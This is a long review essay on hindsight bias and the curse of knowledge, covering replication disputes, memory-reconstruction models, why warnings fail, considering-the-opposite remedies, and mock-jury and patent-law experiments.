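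Feedback helped somewhat with this choice. Another 59 students chose six times between the earnings of informed and uninformed guessers from the experiment with the clips, and paid ten cents each time they picked an informed one. The share who picked an informed guesser fell from 37% in the second round to 19% in the last, after the students had started to learn how many people spotted the difference. So some people can learn to avoid harmful information. The experiment didn't test whether people who already have the information can learn to guess better.

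Experts can't choose to be uninformed, and the bias may affect them too. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in a 1999 study by Hinds, experts on a piece of telephone equipment were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would need to learn the basics. The experts also resisted the techniques Hinds tried for correcting their underestimates. Tullis and Feder (2022) report in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* that instructing people to focus on the other person's perspective did not reduce the bias, and that rewards and penalties did not reduce it in accounting decisions.

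### The dispute over false beliefs

Some psychologists think the curse of knowledge also explains a well-known mistake of young children. In a false-belief task, a child watches somebody put an object in one place and leave the room. A second person then moves the object. Most three-year-olds say the first person will look for it in the new place. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom found that children aged three to five misjudged another person's knowledge only when they knew more than that person, and that the youngest were the most biased.

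Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, then looked for the same error in adults. Their participants, 155 Yale students, read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that the red one now stands where the blue one was. The students estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Students who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34%, while those who knew only that the violin had moved gave it 23%. They also gave the blue container, where Vicki believes the violin is, 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which stood elsewhere, had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge biases their predictions when they can think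 of a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it.

Later results were weaker. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, tested 225 people online and found no significant effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with 3,074 people in total. They estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. The two replications agree quite well, because Bridgers and Frank's test statistic for the red container also corresponds to an effect of about 0.20. With about 50 people in each group, Birch and Bloom had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small.

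Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubted that the task measures the right thing. In one experiment, they added a group that read that the sister had rearranged the containers, but not that she had moved the violin. These people put the chance that Vicki would look in the red container at 29%, even though they had no secret knowledge that could have biased them towards it. People who knew that the violin had moved but not where put it at 22%. When the researchers combined all seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the red container were not significantly less likely to expect Vicki to look in the blue one than people who didn't know where it was.

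Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, suggested that the effect had shrunk because many of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's participants saw Vicki as an outsider, and people may project their own thoughts less onto outsiders. They ran three experiments with about 1,300 people. When the character belonged to the participants' own group, the effect returned in the first experiment, at 0.47 standard deviations, and also appeared in the other two. But the results did not support their explanation for the weak replications, because across the three experiments people were about as biased when the character was from another group or was a dog.

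Evidence from other tasks is divided too. Bernstein, Coolin and colleagues tested 266 people aged 3 to 92 on a different false-belief task, and every age group had trouble setting aside what they knew. O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, tracked young adults' mouse movements in three experiments and found no evidence of bias when the participants reported another person's false belief.

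Adults probably do make this error, but in Vicki's case it is small. The curse of knowledge can be larger in other tasks. In Loewenstein and colleagues' clips, knowing the solution raised the guesses by almost a standard deviation. To predict where Vicki will look, adults only have to remember that she was outside. They have no single fact like that to rely on when predicting how many people will spot a missing shadow, or how convincing an argument would seem to someone who hadn't seen its conclusion.

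### When one's own knowledge is a good guide

People who know the answer to a quiz question have some reason to think that others know it too, since people are more likely to know facts that are widely known. Tullis and Feder describe relying on one's own knowledge as a quick method that generally works well. The law of iterated expectations doesn't rule this method out, because the law assumes that the better-informed person knows what information the others had and what they would conclude from it. Someone who is unsure about this can reasonably treat the truth as a clue to what others think, much as Hedden argued about hindsight, so a *w* above 0 is not always a mistake.

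One way to tell a reasonable inference from a bias is to check whether uninformed people guess better. Camerer and colleagues had 31 Chicago students guess the first group's average forecast without seeing the actual earnings, and these guesses showed no systematic error. The reports alone were enough to predict what readers would think, so the informed people would have done better to ignore the actual earnings. Guesses about the clips were also much closer to the truth when people made them without the solution.

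With quiz questions, however, seeing the answer often helps people predict whether others will know it, because a surprising answer is a sign that few will, as Loewenstein and colleagues point out. An answer can help people rank questions by difficulty while making all of them seem easier than they are, which may explain why Fischhoff still found the largest bias on surprising answers such as Aladdin's nationality. Tullis and Feder found both effects when they asked 131 students to estimate how many of their peers could answer each of 40 questions. When the students saw the correct answers, they were better at telling hard questions from easy ones, but they overestimated their peers by more.

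Hindsight bias also depends on the reasons given with an answer. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Yopchick and Kim about a fictional battle. Some people learned who had won and a fact that explained the victory, such as the winners' better discipline. They thought that an uninformed reader would find this result more likely than people in a control group did. There was no bias when the fact was irrelevant, and the bias reversed when the better-disciplined side had lost. If this holds for arguments, a judge should be most at risk when an answer comes with a reason that seems to explain it, which is how a debater would normally present it.

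Tullis and Feder also question whether people rely too much on their own knowledge. In their first experiment, students answered the same questions three times and saw the correct answers each time. Their scores rose from 43% to 88%, but their estimates of what untrained peers would know rose only from 53% to 57%. The students evidently discounted most of what they had just learned. Tullis and Feder think such discounting may be harder outside the laboratory, where people forget how they came to know something.

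In Tullis and Feder's last experiment, 352 students first studied some of the answers. About half then answered each question just before estimating how many peers would know it, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The others made all their estimates before answering. They relied less on their own knowledge (a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.55) but were no better at telling which questions their peers would find hard. Tullis and Feder conclude that people struggle mainly because they lack good clues about what others know.

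The experiment only partly supports this. Tullis and Feder judge overreliance by comparing these weights with how well a student's own knowledge predicted what others knew, which was about 0.35. By that standard, both groups still relied too much on their own knowledge, so the experiment tested only a modest reduction in overreliance. But the idea that people lack clues fits Wu and colleagues' experiment with blurred photographs, in which people became less biased when they could see where uninformed viewers had looked. The idea may also explain why telling people to discount their own knowledge has so little effect, since the instruction gives them no information about what anyone else would think.

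## Why warnings fail and why arguing for another answer works better

Psychologists have proposed several causes of hindsight bias, and whether a warning could help depends on the cause. If people exaggerate what they knew because they want to look clever, they could stop once somebody points it out. But if learning the answer has changed how they understand the question, knowing about the bias may not help them much. Blank, Musch and Pohl wrote in 2007 that no single theory explains all the findings, probably because several processes are at work.

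### How a new answer changes old knowledge

Fischhoff thought that people who hear an answer immediately fit it together with everything else they know about the subject. They reinterpret old facts to agree with the answer and form stronger links to the facts that support it. For example, students who believed the British had beaten the Gurkhas gave more weight to the officers' caution than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff thought this habit was probably useful in itself, but people don't notice themselves doing it, so they mistake their new view of the subject for the one they had before.

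Roese and Vohs describe a 1999 experiment that found changes of this kind. Carli had people read about a romantic encounter and told some of them that it had ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details in ways that fitted the rape. Explanations seem to help an answer fit in. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) report in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* that Wong gave people either the true results of 12 studies of teaching methods or the opposite results. Results seemed more obvious when an explanation came with them.

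The bias can appear even when nobody reveals the answer. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Groß and colleagues asked people to estimate values for various objects, then taught them the true values of other objects of the same kind. People later remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and they also became better at estimating values for new objects. Telling them to ignore the answer would have been useless, because they had never seen it and had only learned more about the subject.

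Fischhoff suspected that people can't reverse this process at will. He cited an experiment by Zillmann and Cantor in which people retaliated less against someone who provoked them if they had heard about mitigating circumstances beforehand. The same information had little effect once they had taken the provocation at face value.

But the earlier judgment can't be completely lost. When Hasher, Attig and Alba convinced people that the answer they had received was false, the bias broke down. If the answer had overwritten their earlier judgment, they would have had nothing to go back to. It seems more likely that the judgment survives at least in part but is hard to recall while people still believe the answer. A warning doesn't change that, because it gives them no reason to doubt the answer.

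### How people rebuild a forgotten judgment

In a memory design, people who have forgotten their original answer have to infer it from what they know now. Fischhoff noted that the bias grew with the delay. It was slight when people recalled their answers straight away, larger after an hour, and larger again in the study of Nixon's trips, where they waited weeks or months. The materials also differed between these experiments, so the delay may not explain the whole increase.

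Two computer models describe the rebuilding in detail. The first is called SARA, for Selective Activation and Reconstructive Anchoring. In this model, people make an estimate by sampling related ideas from memory, and learning the answer makes the ideas closest to it easier to find. Here is a simplified example. Suppose that five possible heights for the Eiffel Tower come to mind equally easily (150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 metres), and that a person's estimate is their average, 250. The person then learns that the tower is 300 metres high, which makes the three figures within 50 metres of the truth twice as easy to recall. The new average is:

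(150 + 200 + 2 × 250 + 2 × 300 + 2 × 350) / 8 ≈ 269

If the person has forgotten the original estimate and rebuilds it this way, the answer moves 38% of the way to the truth (18.75/50).

The other model, RAFT (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take the Best), is about choices between two options. Under the "take the best" rule, people compare the options on their most reliable clue and move to the next clue only if that one doesn't decide between them. Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger. You don't know whether city A has a major airport, and a weaker clue leads you to choose city B. You then learn that A is larger and infer that it probably has a major airport. When you later try to remember your choice, you go through the clues again, and this time the airport clue favors A.

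In both models, the bias is a side effect of learning something, and people can avoid it only if they still remember their original judgment. This fits the experiment by Hell and colleagues, in which students showed much less bias on estimates for which they had written down a reason. It also fits a small 1987 experiment, mentioned by Wu and colleagues, in which Davies reduced the bias by showing people a written record of what they had thought before they learned the outcome.

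A warning provides no such record. The person in the example might learn from it that 269 is probably too high, but not whether the original estimate was 250 or 220.

### When an answer feels obvious

Another explanation is that people judge how predictable something was by how easily it comes to mind. The right answer comes to mind easily because they have just read it, but they take this ease as a sign that it was always obvious. Psychologists call the ease of processing something its *fluency*.

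Wu and colleagues found some support for this in their experiment with blurred photographs. People who had seen the sharp photograph showed about twice as much bias as people who had only read whether it contained a human. Both groups knew the answer, but those who had seen the photograph could recognise the person at once, while the others probably made several wrong guesses first. Those who had seen the photograph also knew where to look, so this result doesn't isolate the feeling of ease.

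Other experiments separate the feeling from the information better. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) describes one in which people recalled six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Recalling twelve was harder, and the people who did so rated themselves as less assertive, although they had more examples. When the experimenters suggested that background music might be interfering with people's memory, those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive. Roese and Vohs report that the feeling of ease or difficulty likewise stopped affecting hindsight bias when people could blame the feeling on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

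If this theory is right, it should be enough to warn people that the answer feels obvious because they have just seen it. Fischhoff told people something close to this, that those who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong one. The warning still failed, which is a problem for the theory. One possible reply is that the warning was a general remark people read before answering 27 questions, while the music played during the task and gave them a specific thing to blame.

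### Wanting to look knowledgeable

People may also exaggerate what they knew to impress others or to feel better about themselves. Roese and Vohs add that many people want the world to be orderly and predictable, and that those who want this more strongly show more hindsight bias.

The evidence on self-esteem is contradictory. In several studies, people showed less bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, as if they were avoiding blame ("I never could have seen it coming"). Other studies found the opposite. For example, Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu in 1999 showed more hindsight bias after he lost the election than his opponents did. One proposed explanation is that people deny having foreseen a failure when they were in control, but claim to have foreseen it when they were only watching. This is plausible but hard to refute, because it allows for effects in both directions.

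If people were simply showing off, a warning or a reward for accuracy should stop them. Fischhoff pointed out that he had given his participants little reason to show off. He told the memory group that he was testing their memory, and the others that he wanted to know how difficult the questions seemed. He also directly challenged the warned group to avoid the bias, without success. Students in his 1975 experiments were about as biased when they guessed what strangers had thought, even though overrating a stranger would not make the students look cleverer.

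Paying people to be accurate has not worked much better. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, who found no replicated study in which people broke the rules of rational choice at low stakes but followed them at high stakes. Extra effort helps people who already have a suitable method, but the rest "will just do the wrong thing with more gusto". Self-interest probably contributes more to the bias after a lost election or a failure at work than in a quiz about absinthe, where it seems unlikely to be the main cause.

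### What people would need to correct the bias

Fischhoff thought that for a warning to work, the psychologist has to understand the cause of the bias, explain it clearly, and give people something they can use. He assumed that he had done the first two and concluded that people couldn't use what he had told them, because it is extremely difficult to ignore something as important as the right answer.

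To correct their answers, people would need to know either how large the bias is or what they would have thought without it. Most warnings provide neither. Fischhoff's included an example with a bias of 10 points, but the bias varies widely between questions. In his second experiment, it was about 19 points for Aladdin's nationality and could be almost nothing for easy questions. Someone who took 10 points off every right answer would still have been too high on Aladdin and would have been too low on an easy question, such as the one about Snow White's dwarfs. People can't choose the right correction for each question because, once they know the answer, they can no longer judge how surprising it would have been.

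People didn't even make the crude correction of lowering their estimates, perhaps because they thought the warning applied to others. Someone who hasn't noticed their own view change has no obvious reason to make that correction.

An experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard suggests that explaining a bias to people can sometimes reduce it. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false feedback on their performance. Even after the experimenters admitted that the feedback was false, people still believed that they were good or bad at the task. But when the experimenters also discussed why first impressions persist and how to weaken them, the mistaken beliefs largely disappeared. These people had learned that the original information was false, though, as in the experiment by Hasher, Attig and Alba. People with hindsight bias usually know something true, and they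 have to answer as if they didn't know it while still believing it.

### Explaining how things could have turned out differently

The first three explanations suggest that people should do better if they recall the reasons for another answer. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*) tested this by having people read descriptions of scientific studies, because results often seem obvious once people have heard them. A hindsight group learned a study's result, while a foresight group only considered it as a possibility. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought they were more likely to replicate.

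This comparison avoids part of Hedden's objection that outcomes are evidence. A result gives some reason to expect the same result next time, but the foresight group was supposed to imagine that the result had occurred and take it into account too. It is hard to see why a real result should be better evidence about a replication than the same result is when people suppose it has occurred.

Slovic and Fischhoff then had some people who knew the results explain how the studies could have come out the other way. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

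The basic effect has held up well. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. But in this replication they were testing for the bias, not whether the remedy works.

In 1988, Arkes and colleagues tried a similar remedy on clinicians, who read a patient's symptoms and considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. They then learned which one was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true, including the wrong ones. According to Roese and Vohs, the clinicians who gave reasons were less biased than the others, though some bias remained.

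Roese and Vohs call considering the opposite consistently effective and cite further studies in accounting, law and politics. But Wu and colleagues counted 18 judgment questions in five studies of hindsight bias and found that considering alternatives significantly reduced the bias on 10, increased it on two and had no significant effect on six. One of the increases was in Slovic and Fischhoff's own study. If the remedy did nothing, we would expect fewer than one significant reduction in 18 questions by chance, so it evidently helps in some cases, but it is far from reliable.

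Munnich and colleagues may have removed hindsight bias by accident. In two experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students, they expected people who knew the results of four studies to find those results less surprising and more likely to replicate. Only two of the 16 comparisons between groups were statistically significant. They had asked everyone to explain how each study could have turned out differently, and they suspect that this removed the bias. No group skipped this step, so we can't be sure. People who didn't know the results also had to explain why the actual result might occur, which could have made it seem more obvious to them and hidden a difference between the groups.

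The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative leads people to think of several others. A later study by Hirt and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how easily people can imagine the alternative. Basketball fans who considered a different division winner made less biased judgments when that team was strong, but only if they enjoyed thinking hard. The benefit carried over to their predictions about American football and television comedies.

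It is less clear why the remedy works. Roese and Vohs think that it brings neglected information back to mind and reminds people that an outcome usually has many possible causes. But explaining something can also make people believe it for no good reason. In a 1980 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, some people explained data suggesting that risk-taking makes someone a better firefighter, and others explained data suggesting the reverse. They kept believing the conclusion after they learned that the data were fake. So considering the opposite may add a second bias that pushes the other way, rather than restore people's earlier view. That could make their average judgment more accurate while leaving individual judgments wrong.

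### Two reasons or ten

If hindsight bias came only from forgetting reasons, thinking of more reasons should help more. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), using Fischhoff's story about the Gurkhas. They suspected that people who struggle to think of reasons would conclude that there aren't many.

In their second experiment, Sanna and colleagues divided 79 students into four groups. One group didn't learn who had won. The other three read that the British or the Gurkhas had won. The researchers asked one of these three groups to list two ways the losing side could have won, and another to list ten. The students who knew the outcome then estimated how likely they would have thought it if they hadn't been told.

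| Group | Probability given to the reported winner |
|---|---|
| Not told the outcome | 48.3% |
| Told the outcome | 58.2% |
| Told the outcome, asked for two thoughts | 54.3% |
| Told the outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 68.0% |

For the group that didn't know the outcome, the figure is the average probability they gave to whichever side they were asked about. Knowing the outcome raised the estimate by 9.9 points, and trying to list ten alternatives doubled the increase to 19.7 points. Students in that group listed 8.8 thoughts on average and gave the task a median difficulty of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for the group that listed two. Among students who listed thoughts, those who found it harder also tended to give the actual outcome a higher probability (a correlation of 0.78).

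The first experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a 55.2% chance of winning to the side they were asked about. Students who knew which side had won gave the losing side a 44.7% chance after two thoughts and a 24.1% chance after ten.

The evidence that listing two thoughts helps is much weaker. In both experiments, students who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, which Sanna and colleagues took as evidence that the remedy worked. But in the second experiment, these students also did not differ significantly from those who knew the outcome and listed nothing. The difference was 3.9 points, or about 40% of the bias, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so listing two thoughts could have removed all of the bias or made it somewhat worse.

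The content of the thoughts may also matter. One student wrote that the losing side could have won with more fighters, a thought that also helps explain why they lost. Roese and Vohs note that imagining a different outcome can increase hindsight bias when it draws attention to a satisfying cause, as in "If she had trained harder, she would have won". A list of ten such thoughts might increase the bias even if it were easy to write. The experiments in which people could blame the lighting for their difficulty count against this explanation, because the thoughts hadn't changed.

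Another reason for caution is that Sanna and his collaborators produced much of the evidence that considering too many alternatives increases hindsight bias. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, questioned data in some of his work, and journals retracted several of his later papers. Independent replications would therefore be especially valuable. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives. This is sensible, but experiments that compare two thoughts with ten can't show where between them the harm begins.

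People who read somebody else's reasons don't have to struggle to think of them. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Wänke, Bless and Biller in which some people wrote arguments and others only read them. Readers were more persuaded by a long list than by a short one, unlike the people who wrote them. This suggests that having an opponent supply the reasons, in court or in an AI debate, might avoid the problem.

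In one experiment, however, hindsight bias was larger among people who had read arguments for the losing side. Ash (2006), in *Can Exposure to Post-outcome Information "Debias" the Hindsight Bias?*, had 133 students read about a tennis match or a battle, with equally strong evidence for both sides. They judged who was likely to win and then learned the outcome. Some also read arguments for one side, which only repeated facts from the story. A week later, they tried to remember their original judgments. The bias was 0.25 standard deviations both for students who had read no arguments and for those who had read arguments for the winner, but 0.48 for those who had read arguments for the loser.

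Ash suggests that the loser's arguments made the result more surprising, so students worked harder to make sense of it. Students who read those arguments did find the result more surprising than those who read arguments for the winner. But the differences in bias were not statistically significant, and Ash calculated that the study had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of this kind. The students also read the arguments a week before they had to remember their judgments. Arguments might help more if people read them just before judging.

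### Advising people and requiring them

Fischhoff's failed warning also advised people to think of reasons for the wrong answer, much as Slovic and Fischhoff later asked people to do. But advising people to do this is different from making them do it. Fischhoff's participants had 27 questions to answer and only had to write down probabilities, so they could easily ignore the advice. People also tend to stop at the first explanation they find, as Roese and Vohs point out, and someone who already finds the right answer obvious may see little point in defending the wrong one.

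In Munnich and colleagues' first experiment, explanations were compulsory, but people who had just learned and explained a result still wrote the shortest accounts of how it could have been different. This suggests that they made less effort. If so, people may well make no effort when writing an explanation is optional.

Fischhoff did find one sign that his warning had an effect. For wrong answers, it reduced the bias most on the questions where the bias had been largest, with a correlation of 0.635. But chance alone can produce such a pattern. If the unwarned group happened to do unusually badly on a question, the warned group would probably do better on it, whatever its instructions. Fischhoff also found the correlation while searching the data afterwards, so it is weak evidence.

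Besides the difference between advice and a requirement, another possible explanation is that considering the opposite suits scientific studies and diagnoses better than quiz questions. Most people who have read a description of an experiment can imagine how it might have gone differently. But someone who knows no biology will have few reasons to offer for either meaning of "adaptive radiation", even if a psychologist insists on hearing some.

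The small samples are a problem here too. Fischhoff's result had a margin of error of about 45% of the bias, so his advice could have reduced the bias nearly as much as the two thoughts appeared to in Sanna and colleagues' experiment. None of these studies compared advice with a requirement on the same questions. The requirement probably works better, since people can't benefit from reasons they never think of, but so far this is mostly an inference from separate experiments.

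## Warnings and opposing arguments in court

Courts often ask people who already know an outcome to decide what was foreseeable beforehand. Roese and Vohs note that in many countries the law allows a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. An investigation can help establish the cause of an accident, but its findings are not supposed to count against a decision someone made before the accident.

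To reduce hindsight bias in a trial, the court judge can warn the jurors about it, or the defendant's lawyer can argue against it. Researchers have tested whether either method works on mock jurors, and whether professional court judges are less biased than jurors.

### The Duluth flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based their experiment on a negligence case. American courts usually hold people liable for an accident only if they failed to take reasonable care, and many define reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the loss the accident would cause. The defendant should have taken the precaution if:

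*B* < *P* × *L*

*P* has to be the probability as it appeared before the accident.

In the experiment, 76 Stanford students watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator during the winter, when no boats used the river. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and dam the water, and an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. The instructions told the students that, by Hand's formula, the operator was worth paying for only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

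The foresight group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The two hindsight groups heard the same evidence at a trial. They learned that the city had not hired an operator, that a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, and that the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. They had to hold the city liable if they thought the chance of a flood had been above 10%.

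The court judge also gave one of the hindsight groups a two-part warning. Before the testimony, the judge said that the probability might be hard to assess because the accident had already occurred, and asked jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all.

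| Group | Decision | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The city should hire an operator | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Hindsight | The city is liable | 58% (15 of 26) |
| Hindsight, with warning | The city is liable | 56% (14 of 25) |

The judge had told both hindsight groups to use only the information available when the city made its decision, so the warning was added to an instruction to ignore the outcome, as in Fischhoff's quiz experiment. Both groups had also heard the city's lawyer argue that the flood had been too unlikely to justify the expense, so an ordinary opposing argument was not enough to prevent the bias.

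The warned group also heard an extra argument. The city's lawyer asked these jurors to imagine that there had been no flood, and to consider the waste of paying somebody to sit in a booth all winter. The experiment therefore tested a neutral warning only together with an opponent's appeal to imagine another outcome, and the combination seemed to have no effect.

But the groups were very small. The bias was about 34 percentage points, and the warning reduced findings of liability by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way. The warning could therefore have removed most of the bias or made it much worse. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may have missed the instructions or not followed them, since nobody made them state any alternatives.

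The foresight group may have been closer to the truth. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8% of them, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood would also require something to get stuck under the bridge. But the records were from before the bridge was built, and the bridge created the danger. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that people may underestimate the risk of things that haven't happened yet.

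The flood was also some evidence about the risk. The averages in the paper imply that the foresight group put the annual chance of a flood at about 9%, and the hindsight groups at about 13%. By the formula from Hedden's argument, this rise would be reasonable if the first estimate had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which is not much uncertainty. Because the threshold lay between 9% and 13%, a small change in the estimate could reverse the verdict. But the city's liability depends on what it should have concluded from the evidence it had, and one flood is little evidence of that, even if a juror could say it showed how dangerous the bridge was all along.

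Some students may also have chosen a verdict first and a probability afterwards. Those who held the city liable gave an average of 17.8%, close to the 15.9% from foresight participants who wanted an operator. Students who made the opposite decisions gave averages of 6.5% and 7.0%, respectively. Many picked round figures on either side of the 10% threshold, such as 5% or 15%. Kamin and Rachlinski think the threshold drew people's estimates towards it, but the flood may also have made some students want to blame the city.

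### Judging whether an invention was obvious

Patent law raises the same problem. In the United States, an inventor can't get a valid patent for something that would already have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The people who decide this have normally seen the invention, so they know the solution the inventor had to find.

Mandel (2006) tested this in *Patently Non-Obvious* with two inventions from real court cases. One was a baseball marked with finger positions, for teaching people to pitch without a coach. The other was a fishing lure made of plastic with salt mixed in. Law students read about the problem and the existing technology, and some also read about the solution. For the baseball, 24% of those who hadn't read the solution thought that solving the problem would be obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23% and 59%.

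Mandel also tested an instruction modeled on those American courts give juries. It told people to avoid hindsight and to ignore both the fact that the inventor had found a solution and what that solution was, but it did not reduce the bias. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), people who had seen an invention and called it obvious were also more confident than people who had not seen a solution but expected one to be obvious.

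These differences are larger than the one in the Duluth experiment, but the wording of the questions may explain part of them. *Not So Obvious after All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) points out that Mandel asked the foresight group whether *a* solution was obvious and the hindsight group whether *this* solution was. The first question also requires people to guess whether any solution exists. Mandel's participants had only about a page of information, while a real jury hears one side describe the inventor's false starts and the other describe the hints in earlier technology.

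Lunney and Johnson ran their own experiment about a cheap toothbrush that would clean between and behind the teeth. This time both groups seem to have answered the same question, and the difference was smaller but still significant. Of the people who hadn't seen the solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had.

A third group read four possible solutions and learned that only one had really been invented, but not which one. Only 38% called the real one, which was second on the list, obvious. Seeing alternatives may have reduced hindsight bias, as considering the opposite often does. But people may also have felt that they should call only one solution obvious, since 90% called the first on the list obvious and only 6% called the last one obvious.

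A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before reading the four solutions, and 58% of them called the real one obvious. Lunney and Johnson conclude that people without technical skill overestimate how hard inventions are, and that seeing the solution may correct this error. They note that 58% is not significantly different from the hindsight group's 70%. But it is about as close to the foresight group's 48%, and with 50 people the study could not reliably show which of the two groups the fourth resembled more.

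Their stronger, more general objection is that a difference between two groups shows that knowing the solution changes people's judgments, but not which group is right. The two real cases provide no clear standard either, because court judges disagreed about whether the inventions were obvious. Still, if knowing the solution only corrected for a lack of skill, Mandel's instruction should have made people less accurate by keeping them from using it. But the instruction made little difference, which suggests that people can't choose how much to use an answer they have seen.

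### Closing arguments and stronger instructions

Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, had more success with a lawyer's argument. In a commercial case, the defence lawyer told mock jurors that the plaintiff wanted them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", an American term for people who criticise a team's decisions after the game. The lawyer asked them not to judge the defendants this way, and the bias fell significantly.

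The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants, describes a defence of this kind. The lawyers offered a plausible alternative to what had happened and pointed out which information had become available only afterwards. They also asked jurors several times to concentrate on the period before the outcome and explicitly warned them against second-guessing. Significantly fewer mock jurors then found negligence. The defence included much more than a warning, and we can't tell which part of it mattered.

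The same appeal did not work in a patent case, according to 271 Patent Blog. One possible reason is that a defence lawyer in a negligence case can describe a world in which the accident didn't happen. Jurors in a patent case have to look at the invention to decide whether it was obvious, and they often have no equally clear alternative to imagine.

Other researchers have studied lawsuits against auditors, the accountants who check a company's financial statements. If the company later collapses or turns out to have committed fraud, the auditor's decisions can look careless. Psychologists call it an *outcome effect* when people think worse of a decision because it had a bad result. This overlaps with hindsight bias, but a person can blame an auditor more after a fraud without thinking the fraud was easier to foresee. A 2006 review, *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors'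 evaluations*, found the effect robust among both jurors and court judges.

In 1994, Lowe and Reckers had mock jurors rank the likelihood of several outcomes for a company, and this reduced hindsight bias. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, doubts that courts would use the method, since a lawyer is unlikely to get permission to give jurors a written exercise. Kamin and Rachlinski were more hopeful and suggested that a court could put the exercise on the verdict form.

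In *Debiasing the Outcome Effect*, Clarkson, Emby and Watt (2002) tested spoken instructions meant to keep jurors' knowledge of the outcome from influencing their evaluations of an auditor. One instruction only defined hindsight bias and said that research had found it in jurors who evaluated auditors. It had at most a weak effect. A longer version explained that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession would get worse, and that using this knowledge to evaluate the auditor's decisions was "certainly inappropriate and unfair". This significantly reduced the influence of the outcome. So did an instruction that stressed how serious the jurors' evaluation was.

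The longer version may have worked better because it gave jurors a reason to ignore the outcome and examples of what to disregard. The success of the other instruction is puzzling, because Fischhoff also told one of his groups how important their answers were, and this helped little. Clarkson and colleagues infer from the instruction's success that the outcome effect is partly due to motivation.

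Another possible explanation is that jurors became more lenient. Taking a quiz more seriously doesn't push people's answers in any particular direction, but a juror who worries about ruining an innocent auditor can play safe by favoring the auditor. This would reduce the measured effect even if the juror had no better idea of what the auditor could have known. The word "unfair" in the other instruction may also have encouraged leniency.

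Conklin's own experiment has this problem too. He recruited 132 Americans online and gave each of them one of two short cases. In one, a student staged a fake burglary as a prank, and his roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. In the other, two politicians were killed after a speaker at a rally told the crowd to use "any means necessary". Half the participants first read a warning that people tend to overestimate how likely something was once they know it happened. Those who read the warning put the chance that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others. The difference is significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 points.

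Conklin's study had no foresight group, so we don't know whether 41.9% is closer to what people would have said without knowing about the injury. It could be too low, or still much too high. The warning also told people which way they were likely to be wrong, so they could have lowered their estimates without seeing the case any differently. Still, Fischhoff's participants didn't manage even to adjust their estimates in this way.

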